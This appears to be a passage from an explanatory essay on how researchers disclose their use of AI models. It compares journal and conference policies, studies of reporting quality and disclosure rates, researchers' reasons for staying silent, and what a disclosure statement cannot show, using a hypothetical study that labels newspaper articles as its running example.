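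The housing team could meet JCI's two requirements with one sentence saying that it used a named model to label articles and draft code. The PLOS rule would also require it to describe the test on 500 articles, but not to say what result it would have accepted. The team should write the full paragraph wherever it submits, and it also has to check each venue's own rules. SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, requires explicit permission from the copyright holders before authors give copyrighted works to a model, which would be a serious obstacle for a study of 20,000 newspaper articles.

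Writing help may warrant separate disclosure rules because readers need different information about it. If a model mislabels articles, the finding may be wrong and readers can't tell from the paper's text, whereas they can judge a rewritten sentence for themselves. Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, would let authors decide whether to disclose writing help. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* calls for both disclosures, with research use described in the methods section and manuscript preparation in a separate declaration.

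The boundary isn't always clear. A model asked to improve a results section may turn "we found no difference" into "there is no difference", which changes the finding. ACM holds authors responsible for such mistakes. The housing team could add a rule that a person checks every number and conclusion in the edited text against the regression output.

### How much researchers disclose

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies published between November 2022 and December 2024. All named a model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version and 41.1% the full prompts. Fewer than one in five mentioned temperature or similar settings, even though many of the studies were testing models and would be expected to describe them well.

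Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM appeared online:

| | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Only examples or parts of prompts | 25.8% | 40.2% |
| No prompts | 22.6% | 29.5% |

Reporting of versions hardly changed, and reporting of full prompts fell by 21 points. The fall was the only difference that remained significant after Suh and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. This drop is weak evidence about the checklist, though, because the later period lasted only five months and researchers had probably finished many of those studies before the checklist appeared. More authors printed parts of their prompts, perhaps because prompts were getting longer, but the study didn't test this.

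Reporting is also patchy in qualitative research. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025. Three quarters reported no settings, and 45% did not report whether they had used an API, a website or a local model. Full or partial prompts appeared in 61%.

Kempny and colleagues also report that 97% of the studies included human verification, which is 73 of 75. Their table also lists exactly 73 studies, under ethical topics, as addressing the need for human oversight. If the two counts are the same, the 97% may include studies that recommended checking without describing any.

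Computer scientists often disclose AI use, but mostly for editing. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, collected 13,867 disclosure statements, which appeared in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, 16.1% writing or editing code, and 2.1% generating synthetic data. These differences partly reflect how researchers use AI, since many more polish text than generate data. Nobody knows how many used a model in their analysis without disclosing it.

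In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey of 109 computer scientists, respondents considered disclosure most necessary for synthetic data (4.02 on a scale from 1 to 5) and generally unnecessary for editing. They wanted more disclosure when the model had done most of the work with little supervision. Fewer than half wanted the name of the model, whereas all 80 GUIDE-LLM experts voted for reporting the exact version. The survey was about short statements covering every kind of AI use, which may explain part of the difference. Mohapatra and Pruthi also suggest that respondents see the main commercial models as roughly equivalent, but the models are not equivalent when they assign a yes-or-no label to a borderline article.

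Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template based on these ratings. Authors would have to state separately whether they used AI for synthetic data, for new hypotheses and for theoretical frameworks. The template would only recommend disclosing AI use for code and qualitative analysis. This is too lenient for the housing study, whose main finding depends on both the labels and the code. Average ratings show what readers expect, but they are a poor guide to how much damage an error could do.

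Disclosure is much rarer across journals as a whole. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by He and Bu, who classified the policies of more than 5,000 journals and estimated how much text in over a million papers was likely to be AI-generated. The share was similar in journals with and without a policy and rose in both. Over 3,500 journals required disclosure, but the disclosure rate was about 0.1% in 2023 and 0.43% in early 2025.

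He and Bu measured likely AI-written text, so their results don't show how many researchers used a model in their analysis without disclosing it. Their method would not detect AI use in a paper whose authors labelled 20,000 articles with a model but wrote every sentence themselves. It also can't reliably distinguish text that a model wrote from text it only polished.

The rates at the two computer science conferences are about a hundred times higher. The fields and dates differ, but the conferences' rates are probably higher partly because they made disclosure part of submission. EMNLP let authors disclose model use in a checklist, and ICLR encouraged a separate section for it. A specific question at submission may lead more authors to disclose than a policy on a website does.

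### Why authors stay silent

In OUP's survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what to disclose, and 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. One respondent admitted to making AI use "undetectable" because there were no clear rules. Only 36% kept records of their AI use during the research. The others would have to write a methods paragraph from memory, and some probably leave it out for that reason.

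Whether disclosure lowers trust depends on what authors disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, published in 2026, in which people rated research abstracts with different statements about AI use. Readers rated human-written abstracts with AI editing as the clearest, and gave the lowest scores for trust and quality to abstracts written entirely by a model. Without a statement, they speculated about who had written the text, and a disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Authors may therefore gain from disclosing light use of AI, but those who used it heavily have reason to worry about disclosing it. The experiment was about writing abstracts, and readers may react differently to a disclosure about data analysis, especially one that includes error rates.

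Disclosure is riskier for some authors than for others. Disclosing help with translation can reveal to peer reviewers that the author is not a native English speaker. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures about language support from reviewers. They also point out that a statement made in advance can protect an author whose work is wrongly flagged by detection software. Jackson and colleagues promise that JCI will impose no "penalty" for using AI, although a journal can't guarantee that individual reviewers won't penalize it.

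He and Bu describe authors' reluctance to disclose model use as a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford that he would call failing to disclose it a lie, and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. He also wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can tell where it ends. The comparison to a conflict of interest is strongest for analysis, because a reader who doesn't know that a model produced the labels can't ask how often they were wrong. It is weaker for a corrected comma, and rules that treat both uses alike may encourage authors to take neither kind of disclosure seriously.

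### What a complete statement cannot establish

A detailed disclosure can still give readers no information about the paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. According to the statement, the model was used only to improve the language, and the authors took full responsibility. This may have been true of all 95 papers, but 95 teams are unlikely to have used AI in exactly the same way. The housing team's paragraph is harder to copy because its numbers have to match the files in the archive.

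Even a truthful statement doesn't show that the analysis is good. The housing team's paragraph would read the same if both coders had misunderstood the codebook. GUIDE-LLM sets no standard for validation, so a team can complete the validation item whether it checked ten articles or 500, and readers have to look at the numbers to judge the validation.

A list of tasks also leaves out how a model influenced the researchers' decisions. Suppose someone on the housing team asked a chatbot where to divide large schemes from small ones, it suggested 100 dwellings, and the team agreed and put that figure in its plan. The statement "we used a model to label articles and draft code" would still be accurate, and no error rate would reveal the chatbot's influence. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, argues that journals learn that researchers used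 AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes keeping a short record during the work. For the boundary, the housing team would need only one line giving the date, the chatbot's suggestion, the alternatives and the person who decided. A reader could then ask whether the result holds at 50 or 200 dwellings.

If the archive identifies the articles, readers with access to the newspapers can test the labels. At the reported error rate of 9.8%, someone who uses the codebook to label 50 randomly drawn articles should disagree with the final label on about five. Ten or more disagreements would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The fault might lie with the reader, the codebook or the team's coders, but the reader would have good reason to write to the authors.
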